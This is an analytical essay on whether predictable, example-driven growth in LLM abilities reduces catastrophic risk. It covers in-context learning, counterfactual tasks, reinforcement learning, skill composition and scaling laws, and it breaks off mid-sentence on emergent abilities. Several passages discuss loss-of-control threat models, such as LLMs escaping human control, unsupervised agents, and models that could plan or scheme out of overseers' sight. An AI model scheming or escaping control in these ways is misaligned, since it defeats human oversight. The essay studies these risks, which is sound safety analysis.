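# Does predictable, example-driven growth in AI capabilities reduce catastrophic risk?

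## The argument from examples to safety, step by step

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. As developers have built larger LLMs, the models have gained abilities that nobody programmed into them, and researchers disagree about whether such growth could produce a dangerous ability without warning. In 2024 a group from Bath and Darmstadt concluded that it could not. The University of Bath (2024) said that LLMs cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, so they pose no existential threat to humanity and remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

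The announcement accompanied a conference paper by a team led by Iryna Gurevych, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath as a co-author. The team tested LLMs on tasks the models had never seen. The university's example is answering questions about social situations, which LLMs can do without being explicitly trained to. Earlier research had suggested that the models "know" about social situations. Gurevych's team offered a simpler explanation. LLMs can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and the team thought this ability, together with memory and fluency in language, was enough to explain both what the models can do and where they fail. On this account, a bigger model writes better and follows detailed instructions more closely, but it cannot learn a new skill without explicit instruction.

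The university predicted from this that LLMs were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Tayyar Madabushi said it would be premature to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats, though he acknowledged that people can misuse the technology for fake news and fraud. Gurevych was more careful than the headline. She said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", but that the evidence does not support the supposed emergence of the complex thinking that specific threats would require. The German release, TU Darmstadt's *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024), includes "yet" in its title and never calls the models safe.

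### How an LLM gets its abilities

An LLM is a neural network with billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are random when training begins. The developer feeds the network text. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The network learns facts this way, such as that apples grow on trees, without anyone entering them by hand.

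Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its words. If the model gave the correct word a probability of one half, its loss on that word is about 0.69; at one in a hundred, it is about 4.6. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a guide that loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters. A scaling law is a formula that fits this fall and so predicts a model's loss before anyone has built the model.

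Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which continues text and does little else unless the prompt shows it what to do. Given a few worked examples, it can often continue the pattern. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, use the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", to which an LLM answers 12. The model follows the pattern of adding the two numbers and then adding one, even though 11 is a much more common continuation. Picking up a pattern from the prompt like this, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

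The next step is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the base model further on instructions paired with good answers. The model can then do tasks without any examples in the prompt. For their own experiments, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, rewrote data for 37 existing language tasks as instructions. The 2024 argument depends on what instruction tuning adds. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues later reported that 1,000 experiments (thousands, according to the university) found a large overlap between the tasks that models solve from examples and the tasks that instruction-tuned models solve without them. The team inferred that the same mechanism explains both, and that instruction tuning mostly lets a model do without the examples.

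In reinforcement learning, the model tries things and receives a reward for good results. People may judge the results, or, for mathematics and code, a program may check the answer. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy, so this stage is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that abilities come from examples. Developers have used it to build reasoning systems, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In July 2025, less than a year after the Bath forecast, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal score.

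Read plainly, the forecast was wrong, though the forecasters could still defend a narrower reading. Two months before the Olympiad, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues had argued that reasoning systems still extrapolate from their data, and that excelling at something a developer trained the model to do, such as chess, is no sign of general reasoning. That may be correct as a theory of how LLMs work, but it is little reason to think the models are safe, because a model that can plan an attack is equally dangerous whether its developer taught it to plan or it learned to plan without being taught.

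The term "emergent ability" has two meanings here. CSET takes its definition from a 2022 paper, mainly by researchers then at Google, which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, with the further claim that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' scores. The University of Bath used the term for the ability to do tasks that a model has never encountered. A model could gain an untrained ability slowly, over several generations and with plenty of notice, or gain a heavily trained one suddenly. So if Gurevych's team is right that apparently untrained abilities depend on examples, that settles less about sudden jumps than the announcement implied.

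### Catastrophic risk and threat models

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Catastrophic risk is risk at the severe end. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), many large AI companies have promised targeted tests for harms that could cause mass casualties or large-scale financial damage. This report uses those harms as its definition of catastrophe. An existential threat, which the University of Bath denied, is narrower because it endangers humanity as a whole. A model could help kill a hundred thousand people without posing an existential threat.

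A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with which abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which pairs each catastrophic outcome with a scenario of the steps leading to it. The developer then works out which abilities an attacker would need from the model. Companies' usual threat models involve LLMs helping someone build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or automating AI research.

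Gurevych's team was addressing a different worry, which TU Darmstadt describes as LLMs becoming independent and possibly escaping human control. Bengio and colleagues call this loss of control: AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The team answered that worry with its finding that the models show no sign of independent complex thought, and it treated misuse separately, as a matter of fake news and fraud. A novice who builds a biological weapon with help from an LLM that follows instructions fits neither description, because the LLM hasn't escaped anyone's control and the harm is far worse than fraud.

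### The five steps

Put in order, the argument from examples to safety runs as follows.

1. An LLM's abilities come from examples. The model extends patterns in its training data, and the prompt selects which patterns.
2. Because abilities depend on examples, they grow predictably as developers add data, computing power and size.
3. Because abilities grow predictably, developers can foresee a dangerous one before a model has it.
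4. What developers can foresee they can control, by choosing the training examples, limiting what users may ask, or adding safeguards in time.
5. The risk of catastrophe is therefore lower.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues give the shortest version of the argument. They say that LLMs work by context-directed extrapolation, that the resulting abilities are "predictable, controllable", and that fears of agency emerging uncontrollably are "allayed". Gurevych stated a version of step 4 when she said that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all". In the 2025 paper, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues do not claim that all future AI is harmless, and they do not cover agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with tools and little supervision. Leaving out agentic AI is a large exception, since loss of control is mainly a worry about agents.

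Each "because" in the chain needs something that the step before it does not provide. To get from step 1 to step 2, one has to know what the examples are and how far a model can stretch them. Developers often keep their training data confidential, as Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues themselves observe. Bigoulaeva and colleagues, all three of whom worked on the 2024 study, raise a further difficulty. LLMs can answer advanced college science questions and yet fail at tasks that seven-year-olds find easy, so the difficulty of a task for a person is no reliable guide to its difficulty for an LLM. If that is right, a model may depend entirely on its examples and still surprise the people who chose them. (One can also start the chain at step 2 and leave the mechanism aside, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng does when he argues from gradual growth.)

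Step 3 moves from abilities in general to dangerous ones, and it assumes that someone has thought to look for them. Step 4 moves from knowing about dangerous abilities to being able to act on that knowledge, and AI companies have built their safety policies around this link. Under these policies, a developer names a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, and promises specified safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed it. The promise does not strictly require a forecast, since the developer can test the finished model. But safeguards take time to build, and a developer who expects a model to cross the threshold can start building them earlier.

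The word "lower" in step 5 matters because it makes the claim comparative. CSET argues that a sudden jump in a dangerous ability could leave no time for adequate countermeasures, so predictable growth is less risky than unpredictable growth, all else being equal. That seems hard to dispute. The University of Bath went further, reporting the team's conclusion that developers can keep deploying LLMs "without safety concerns", misuse aside. That conclusion needs an additional premise, either that the foreseeable dangers are small or that somebody will reliably deal with them. The experiments tested how LLMs solve language tasks, which has no bearing on whether anybody will reliably deal with the dangers.

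### Three meanings of "predictable"

"Predictable" can refer to at least three different forecasts. One is of the next model's average performance across many tasks. Scaling laws make this kind of forecast for loss, and because performance on all kinds of tasks improves as loss falls, models generally get better at many things as they grow.

It is harder to forecast whether the next model will have a given ability, such as adding three-digit numbers or finding and exploiting a critical flaw in widely used software. CSET's guide uses addition as its example. LLMs added badly until they reached a certain size, and then their scores rose sharply, even though loss had fallen smoothly over the same range of sizes. Other researchers have argued that the jump was an effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

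One can also try to predict what a particular model will do with a particular request. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes the forecasting of AI performance as a research field, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5 per cent, over a set of journeys that vary in how winding the road is and how thick the fog is. System A's performance depends almost entirely on the bends, so a passenger who looks at the map knows roughly what to expect. System B's depends on the fog instead, and predicting how C or D will do requires knowing both. The failures of E and F follow a more complicated pattern, or perhaps none. Somebody who knows only the average cannot tell the six systems apart, although the differences matter to a passenger about to drive into the mountains.

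Gurevych and Tayyar Madabushi moved between these meanings. Tayyar Madabushi set out to answer the fear that bigger models will solve problems nobody can currently predict, which concerns whether a model will have a given ability. The claim that an LLM does only what explicit instructions tell it to do concerns its behaviour in a given case. On that point, Gurevych conceded that she expected LLMs to keep producing plausible falsehoods even as their quality improved. One can predict with confidence that a model will sometimes do this, but it is harder to predict when, and a user with a single question needs to know whether the answer to that question will be false.

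The five steps need different kinds of forecast. The best evidence for step 2 is about average performance. Step 3 requires a forecast of the specific ability that would do the damage. If control means keeping a deployed model from doing harm, step 4 requires some ability to predict how the model will behave in a particular case. A smooth curve for average performance is evidence for step 2, but it does not by itself provide the forecasts that steps 3 and 4 need.

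### Predictable, controllable, safe

The University of Bath treated predictability, controllability and safety as though they went together, but a system can have one without the others. Suppose a car is parked on an icy hill and its handbrake fails. Anyone watching can predict where the car will go, but nobody can control it, and whether it is safe depends on what is at the bottom of the hill. Now suppose the road is dry and a driver is at the wheel. The car is as controllable as a car can be, but the safety of people on the pavement depends on the driver, and good steering makes it easier for a driver who wants to hurt them to do so.

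An LLM that does exactly what its prompt asks is controlled by whoever writes the prompt. That is reassuring if the concern is an LLM with plans of its own. But the same obedience would help a person who wants a weapon, so safety from misuse has to come from abilities the model lacks, requests it refuses, or obstacles outside the model.

Prediction is still useful. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats it as a precondition of both control and safety, because nobody can keep a system within its proper operating conditions without knowing beforehand where it will fail. The resulting rule is to run a system only where one can predict that the risk is low, and to refuse when the estimated probability of harm passes a set limit. Refusing is a separate step from estimating, so a prediction prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

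## Do language models only extend their examples?

Step 1 of the argument is a theory of what an LLM does when it answers a prompt. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues call the theory context-directed extrapolation and place it between two others. Some researchers hold that an LLM is a "stochastic parrot", which only strings together statistically likely words. Others hold that the largest models have begun to reason in a general way, much as people do. In context-directed extrapolation, "extrapolation" has its mathematical meaning: estimating a value outside the known data from the relationship within those data.

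### How a prompt selects a pattern

Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", the model answers 12 instead of the more common 11. It uses ordinary addition from its training and takes the extra one from the completed sums. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues present this answer as proof that LLMs aren't stochastic parrots, but they withdraw much of that claim in an appendix. The completed sums are part of the text too, so 12 may simply be the most likely continuation of the whole prompt, and they concede that nobody can tell the two views apart for base models. The example therefore fits their theory but doesn't favour it over the stochastic parrot view.

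Prompts made of random tokens are more informative, because no model can have memorised them. Olsson and colleagues, whose work the paper draws on, gave models random sequences in which token A had once been followed by token B, and the models continued with B when A appeared again. But Niu and colleagues later found that models do this less well when the tokens are rare in the training data, so even this apparently pure pattern-matching depends partly on training. Other researchers gave LLMs film reviews with the labels swapped, so that good reviews were labelled negative and bad ones positive. The models sorted new reviews by the swapped labels, and could still do so when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar". They took the labels from the prompt, but their ability to tell good reviews from bad presumably came from training.

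Instruction-tuned models can work without the examples. According to the theory, such a model treats a request as a cue to construct the context that examples would otherwise supply. Besides the overlap in solvable tasks reported in 2024, the paper cites a finding by Bigoulaeva and colleagues that the performance of base and instruction-tuned models is correlated. Neither result identifies a mechanism, and we would expect the same correlation if both kinds of model drew on some general ability to reason.

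The theory also limits how far LLMs can get on a scale that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues borrow from education research. The scale runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating, and they think LLMs get as far as understanding. A student who understands verbs can explain what a verb is and pick one out of a sentence. A linguist who works out the parts of speech in a language new to her is applying that knowledge, because nobody has told her which generalisation to use. On this view, the person who writes an LLM's prompt has already made that choice for it.

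If the theory is right, performance should drop when a task departs from what was common in training, even if the method of solving it stays the same. Performance should also depend heavily on the prompt, since a prompt that activates the wrong patterns leaves the model to fall back on whatever is statistically likely. The paper also sets two conditions for showing that an LLM can apply knowledge in the linguist's sense. The model would have to succeed where memory isn't the likely explanation, and where extrapolation guided by the prompt couldn't explain the success. People who can't see the training data can rarely check the first condition. The second is more troubling because it depends on how broadly "extrapolation" is defined. If every correct answer to a new problem counts as an extension of old ones, no result can refute the theory.

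### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

The first prediction can be tested by changing the rules of a familiar task and seeing whether the model can still do it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, including adding two-digit numbers in base nine. Base nine has no digit 9, so you carry when a column reaches nine, and 35 + 46 makes 82 instead of the usual 81. Anyone who understands carrying can make the switch. GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, got 98.2 per cent of the sums right in base ten and 38.6 per cent in base nine. It hadn't simply missed the instruction, because it was right 90 per cent of the time when asked which number comes next in base nine.

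GPT-4 also did worse on less familiar versions of other tasks. It worked out the result of 73.5 per cent of short Python programs, but only 24.8 per cent when told that lists start at position one instead of zero. It judged whether chess openings were legal with 87.8 per cent accuracy. When the knights and bishops were swapped on the starting board, its accuracy fell to 53.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It was also better at adding in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

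Sixteen worked examples in the prompt closed much of the gap, raising GPT-4's accuracy in base-nine addition from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. A defender of the theory can say that the examples directed the model to the right patterns, while a critic can say that a model this accurate in base nine has learned more than a table of base-ten sums. Wu and colleagues treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. They found that models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered version too.

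The size of that improvement is a safety concern whoever is right. The weights were the same in both tests, so a tester who used only the bare instruction would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

A model can also score poorly on an altered task because the change makes the task harder in some unrelated way. Lewis and Mitchell found that LLMs do worse on letter analogies (if "abc" becomes "abd", what does "ijk" become?) when the alphabet is in an unfamiliar order. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes this to trouble with counting. Finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet requires locating a position in a list, which LLMs do badly, so a model could fail these problems without being bad at analogy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own altered tasks may also be inherently harder.

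A more direct test is to compare a model's accuracy with how often the material appears in its training data. Developers seldom publish that data, but EleutherAI has released both its models and the 800 gigabytes of text behind them. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted the numbers in that text and tested the models on arithmetic. Given two worked examples, the largest model, with six billion parameters, got 35.9 per cent of multiplications right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of numbers than on the least frequent tenth. For addition, its average accuracy was 88.2 per cent and the difference was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers appeared in the text millions of times.

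Frequency probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because common numbers are often round, and round numbers are easier to multiply. But the model was also more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which seems to reflect familiarity more than the difficulty of the arithmetic.

Razeghi and colleagues also replaced the operation with a "#" sign, so the model had to infer from examples whether to add or multiply. This task is close to the modified-addition prompt. After 16 examples, the model got 26.2 per cent of the additions and 11 per cent of the multiplications right. The ability to pick up a rule from the prompt, which is central to the theory, was weak in a model of that size.

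Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also cite a planning test by Valmeekam and colleagues that involves rearranging coloured blocks. GPT-4 solved 35.6 per cent of the problems, while people with no special training solved 78 per cent. When Valmeekam and colleagues consistently replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words, leaving the problems otherwise identical, GPT-4's score fell to zero without an example and 2 per cent with one.

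These results all fit step 1, but they are old. Wu and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that the weakness on altered tasks persists in o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning systems, but a sixty-point gap in 2023 is poor evidence of how large the gap is in a current model. The qualitative finding that LLMs do better on what is common in their training data is the most likely to last.

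### Combining skills that training taught separately

A thousand separate skills make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so no developer can supply examples of every combination. A model that could combine its skills freely could do many things nobody had shown it, though it would still need examples of each component skill. Whether that counts as extending examples partly depends on the definition, but the ability to combine skills matters a lot for step 2, because a developer who knew every component skill would still not know which combinations would work.

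Experimental results are mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills, with no training problem that required both skills at once. The models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill alone, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These findings strongly support step 1.

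Other results suggest that the obstacle is smaller than it looks. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. A model that had practised individual problems but never chains gained nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five. It improved substantially on these chains when its earlier training had included some chains of two. An earlier study by Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* acknowledges the tension with its own findings but does not resolve it.

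*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the same idea to ordinary mathematics problems, joining them in pairs so that a model needed the first answer to solve the second. The team then tested its models on chains of three problems. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69.4 per cent after training on pairs, compared with 40.3 per cent after training on single problems. A model with 30 billion parameters averaged 78.4 per cent after training on pairs and 58.5 per cent after training on single problems.

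Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied what models learn from reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. Each solution has a structure, set by the order of the operations and where their results are used. After training, the models solved games with more numbers than they had trained on, and they used structures they had not encountered before. They learned shallow, balanced structures first and remained unreliable on certain lopsided ones, even at the same depth. The models could therefore recombine what they had learned, but not equally well for every structure, and the number of steps alone would not have predicted where they would fail.

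The models that failed in *OMEGA* were deliberately trained without combinations of skills, which developers have no reason to leave out. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills alone may not be enough for combined tasks. It advises developers to favour multi-step problems with checkable answers, particularly for agents, which have to combine many single actions into a working sequence.

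### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Reinforcement learning, which gives the model no solutions to copy, is the hardest part of training to fit into the theory. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that it only guides the model to make better use of patterns it already has. Much research since 2025 has tested a similar claim, mostly by giving models many attempts at each problem.

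The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1 per cent chance per attempt therefore has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. It has the ability in some sense, but a single attempt will rarely show it.

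*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared openly available base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the team read the working behind the rare successes. They found valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved in a set of school-level questions.

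Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made good answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, and that it narrowed the range of problems a model could solve at all. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one did add new kinds of reasoning. We would expect this from step 1, since the stronger model's outputs are new examples.

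Later work supports the same reading. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites research showing that base models already backtrack and check their own work, and that training mainly affects when they do so. It also cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that closely fits context-directed extrapolation: starting a base model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright", recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

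On the opposing side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves the steps a model can already manage and combines them into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Both sides accept that a model that never produces a correct solution earns no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. But it can earn rewards on easier problems that contain the same steps, and getting better at those steps could plausibly let it solve the harder problems. If a problem takes ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, it solves the problem about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it solves the problem about 60 per cent of the time.

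*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looked for new abilities by tracking problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. During training, the model became able to solve a fair number of them but lost the ability to solve other problems. Some of the gains may be luck, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row in 77 per cent of cases. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers updated the model only on the hardest problems, it outperformed its base version on difficult benchmarks at 256 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that ordinary reinforcement learning left models slightly below their base versions on average, while a method that adapts the training problems to the model's current limits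 raised them above. The 2025 result increasingly seems to depend on the training method, a possibility Yue and colleagues had allowed for when they called for longer training and better exploration.

One reason for the disagreement is that nobody knows exactly what data a commercial or open base model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by training their own small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on artificial word problems. Each problem was a chain of arithmetic operations set in a story, such as one about animals in a zoo. In one experiment, they first trained the models on chains of two to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty, accepting an answer only if every step was right.

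For chains of a length the models already knew, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not the score over 128 attempts, matching Yue and colleagues' finding on a smaller scale. Training on chains of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models had learned, raised the 128-attempt score by up to 42 per cent. The models even improved on chains of 15 to 20 operations, where their scores had started near zero.

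In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of early training data that used a second kind of story, including only its simplest two-step problems. When that share was zero or 0.1 per cent, reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skill over to the new stories. When it was 1 per cent, the skill carried over to chains of up to 20 operations.

I think this supports step 1 as literally stated but weakens its broader point. The models did need examples, but a few scattered examples of the simplest kind were enough for reinforcement learning to build on. It is an open question whether so few would be enough for a model thousands of times larger, trained on real text. A review, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), agrees that the conflicting findings are often explained by how well the base model already suits the task.

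The answer also depends on how a new ability is defined. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the trained model solves at least one problem that the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. But an LLM normally gives every possible token some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any answer short enough to write down. Taken literally, the definition makes new abilities almost impossible. In practice, researchers stop at 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts, so their conclusions depend partly on which number they choose.

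How often a model is right matters to someone trying to do harm, because they have to check each answer. If checking means running a program, 256 attempts may be easy. If it means weeks of laboratory work, a model that is right once in a hundred attempts is nearly useless to them. Reinforcement learning that makes the model right most of the time can therefore make a harmless model dangerous, even if it only draws out abilities the model already had.

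### Olympiad mathematics and the question of scope

Language models' gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad count against the University of Bath's forecast more clearly than against the theory behind it. The problems are new each year, so the models probably didn't recall the solutions from memory, and the result goes a long way towards meeting the paper's first condition. It doesn't meet the second, because many solutions to earlier Olympiad problems are in print and a defender of the theory can say that the models extended them.

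The claimed ceiling on what LLMs can do is harder to defend. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* describes proof-writing as a task in which the solver has to choose the relevant lemmas, put them in a valid order and keep track of what depends on what. This is very close to what the linguist does with an unfamiliar language, which is the level LLMs supposedly can't reach. A model's proof of a previously open problem is even harder to attribute to memory, since there is no solution to remember. A defender can always reply that the proof extends known techniques, but then the theory is compatible with anything a mathematician might do, and it gives no reassurance about what a model will be unable to do.

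Another reply is that such systems fall outside the claim. The paper's October 2026 revision excludes agents and tool-using systems, much as the 2025 version set aside agentic AI. The reply is fair for agents, but it doesn't help with reasoning systems, because the paper explicitly covers them and says they work in fundamentally the same way as earlier LLMs. The exclusion also means that whatever safety the theory offers applies to a model that answers prompts, but not once a developer connects that model to tools and lets it work unsupervised.

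The online essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* draws a general warning from this. It agrees with much of step 1 and holds that, misuse aside, LLMs could be made a thousand times larger without developing plans of their own. But on this view LLMs are safe because they lack the general ability to model the world and act on it, which also keeps them from doing revolutionary work. AI companies are trying to remove that limitation. Someone who has already concluded that LLMs are safe may not notice the small design change that makes this false.

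A commenter on the essay objected that one of the two limits might hold without the other. An LLM that can't plan silently, within the single pass of computation that produces a token, might still plan well in writing, and so could take over much human research while people read its reasoning. He put the chance of that at around 15 per cent, and another commenter thought it much higher. If they are right, an LLM could become very capable without scheming in secret. The prospects for control would then be better than the essay suggests, but this would not reduce the risk of misuse.

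### Dangerous work from ordinary examples

Even if step 1 is correct and LLMs only extend their examples, those examples include people breaking into computers, running frauds and building weapons. Most of the work in such projects is also ordinary, such as reading technical papers, finding suppliers, working out why a procedure failed and keeping the plan on schedule. The training data contain many examples of people doing these things for good reasons. A developer who deleted every openly dangerous document would therefore still have taught the model most of the skills these projects need.

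The theory rules out little, as an example from Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues shows. A model trained to answer questions about social situations at work may go on to answer questions about those at home. The researchers call this generalisation, but consider it too narrow to suggest advanced reasoning. By the same standard, a model that has learned to troubleshoot harmless laboratory work could troubleshoot work on a dangerous pathogen without showing advanced reasoning.

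To find out what an LLM can inherently do, they recommend altered tasks, such as arithmetic in another base. To find out only whether the model can solve a task, they recommend standard tests, "regardless of whether it relies on priors". Whether a model can help someone cause mass harm is a question of the second kind.

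## Why a smooth average can hide a sudden ability

Step 2 is the claim that an LLM's abilities grow predictably as developers increase its size, data and computing power. Most of the evidence for it comes from scaling laws, which have predicted loss very well. But loss is an average over all the text in a test, and any one dangerous ability affects only a tiny part of that text.

### What a scaling law predicts

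A scaling law is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies with another raised to a fixed power. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example of a square, whose area is its side length to the power of two. For an LLM with N parameters, the law is

L(N) = L∞ + A × N^(−α)

L is the average loss, and L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became, since no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers find A and α (alpha) by fitting the formula to the losses of models already trained. Training data and computing power follow laws of the same form, with their own constants.

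The exponent α determines how quickly returns diminish. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured it at 0.083 for a family of openly available LLMs, close to the 0.076 that earlier research found. If we ignore L∞, this means that doubling a model's size cuts its loss by about 6 per cent, and multiplying its size by ten cuts it by about 17 per cent. The average loss of the largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, didn't fit the curve, and the team left that model out of the estimate.

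A developer can use the formula to predict the loss of a large model after training a few much smaller ones, and to decide how to divide a budget between parameters and data. But the formula has no term for ability in arithmetic, chemistry or breaking into computers.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore separate two claims that people often conflate. The weak claim is that loss falls as a power law, which a flattening curve would refute. The strong claim is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls, which nobody can refute because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. This is a fair objection to people who warn of unspecified surprises. It is equally a problem for step 2, because we can't predict which abilities the next model will have from the weak claim, however often it is confirmed.

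### Predictable loss, unpredictable arithmetic

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic were building large models themselves when they argued, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), that such models combine highly predictable loss with specific abilities that nobody can predict. Their clearest example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

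They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. Anyone in London can predict that July will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain on the 14th. Similarly, three-digit addition is such a small part of what an LLM predicts that performance on it can change completely without visibly bending the overall curve. The ability may still be foreseeable, since meteorologists forecast rain using information that the seasonal average leaves out.

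Two other examples in the paper are less clear-cut. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25 per cent, all versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, while the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. The gap between those sizes is too wide to tell whether the improvement was sudden. The sizes are closer together in the other example, a set of Google models that write programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

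An ability can also surprise a developer because nobody has asked the model for it, even if it grew slowly. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, which the underlying model had been able to do all along.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected sudden improvements like these in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and defined "emergent ability" as CSET now uses the term. They claimed that nobody could predict such abilities from smaller models, but this claim soon met a serious objection.

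### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their argument starts from the scaling law, under which a model's loss falls smoothly. If the loss on a token is L, the model gives the correct token a probability of p = e^(−L), so p rises smoothly as the loss falls. If researchers count an answer of n tokens as right only when every token is right, and the tokens are independent, the model's accuracy is roughly p^n. For a long answer, accuracy stays close to zero over a wide range of p and then climbs steeply.

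The addition results show how much this can explain. Suppose each answer has three digits and GPT-3 is equally likely to get each one right, independently of the others. Whole-answer scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent then correspond to per-digit scores of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. The smaller models would have been getting some digits right but receiving no credit for them.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. They also kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A small test can easily miss this, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a hundred-question test about 90 per cent of the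 time.

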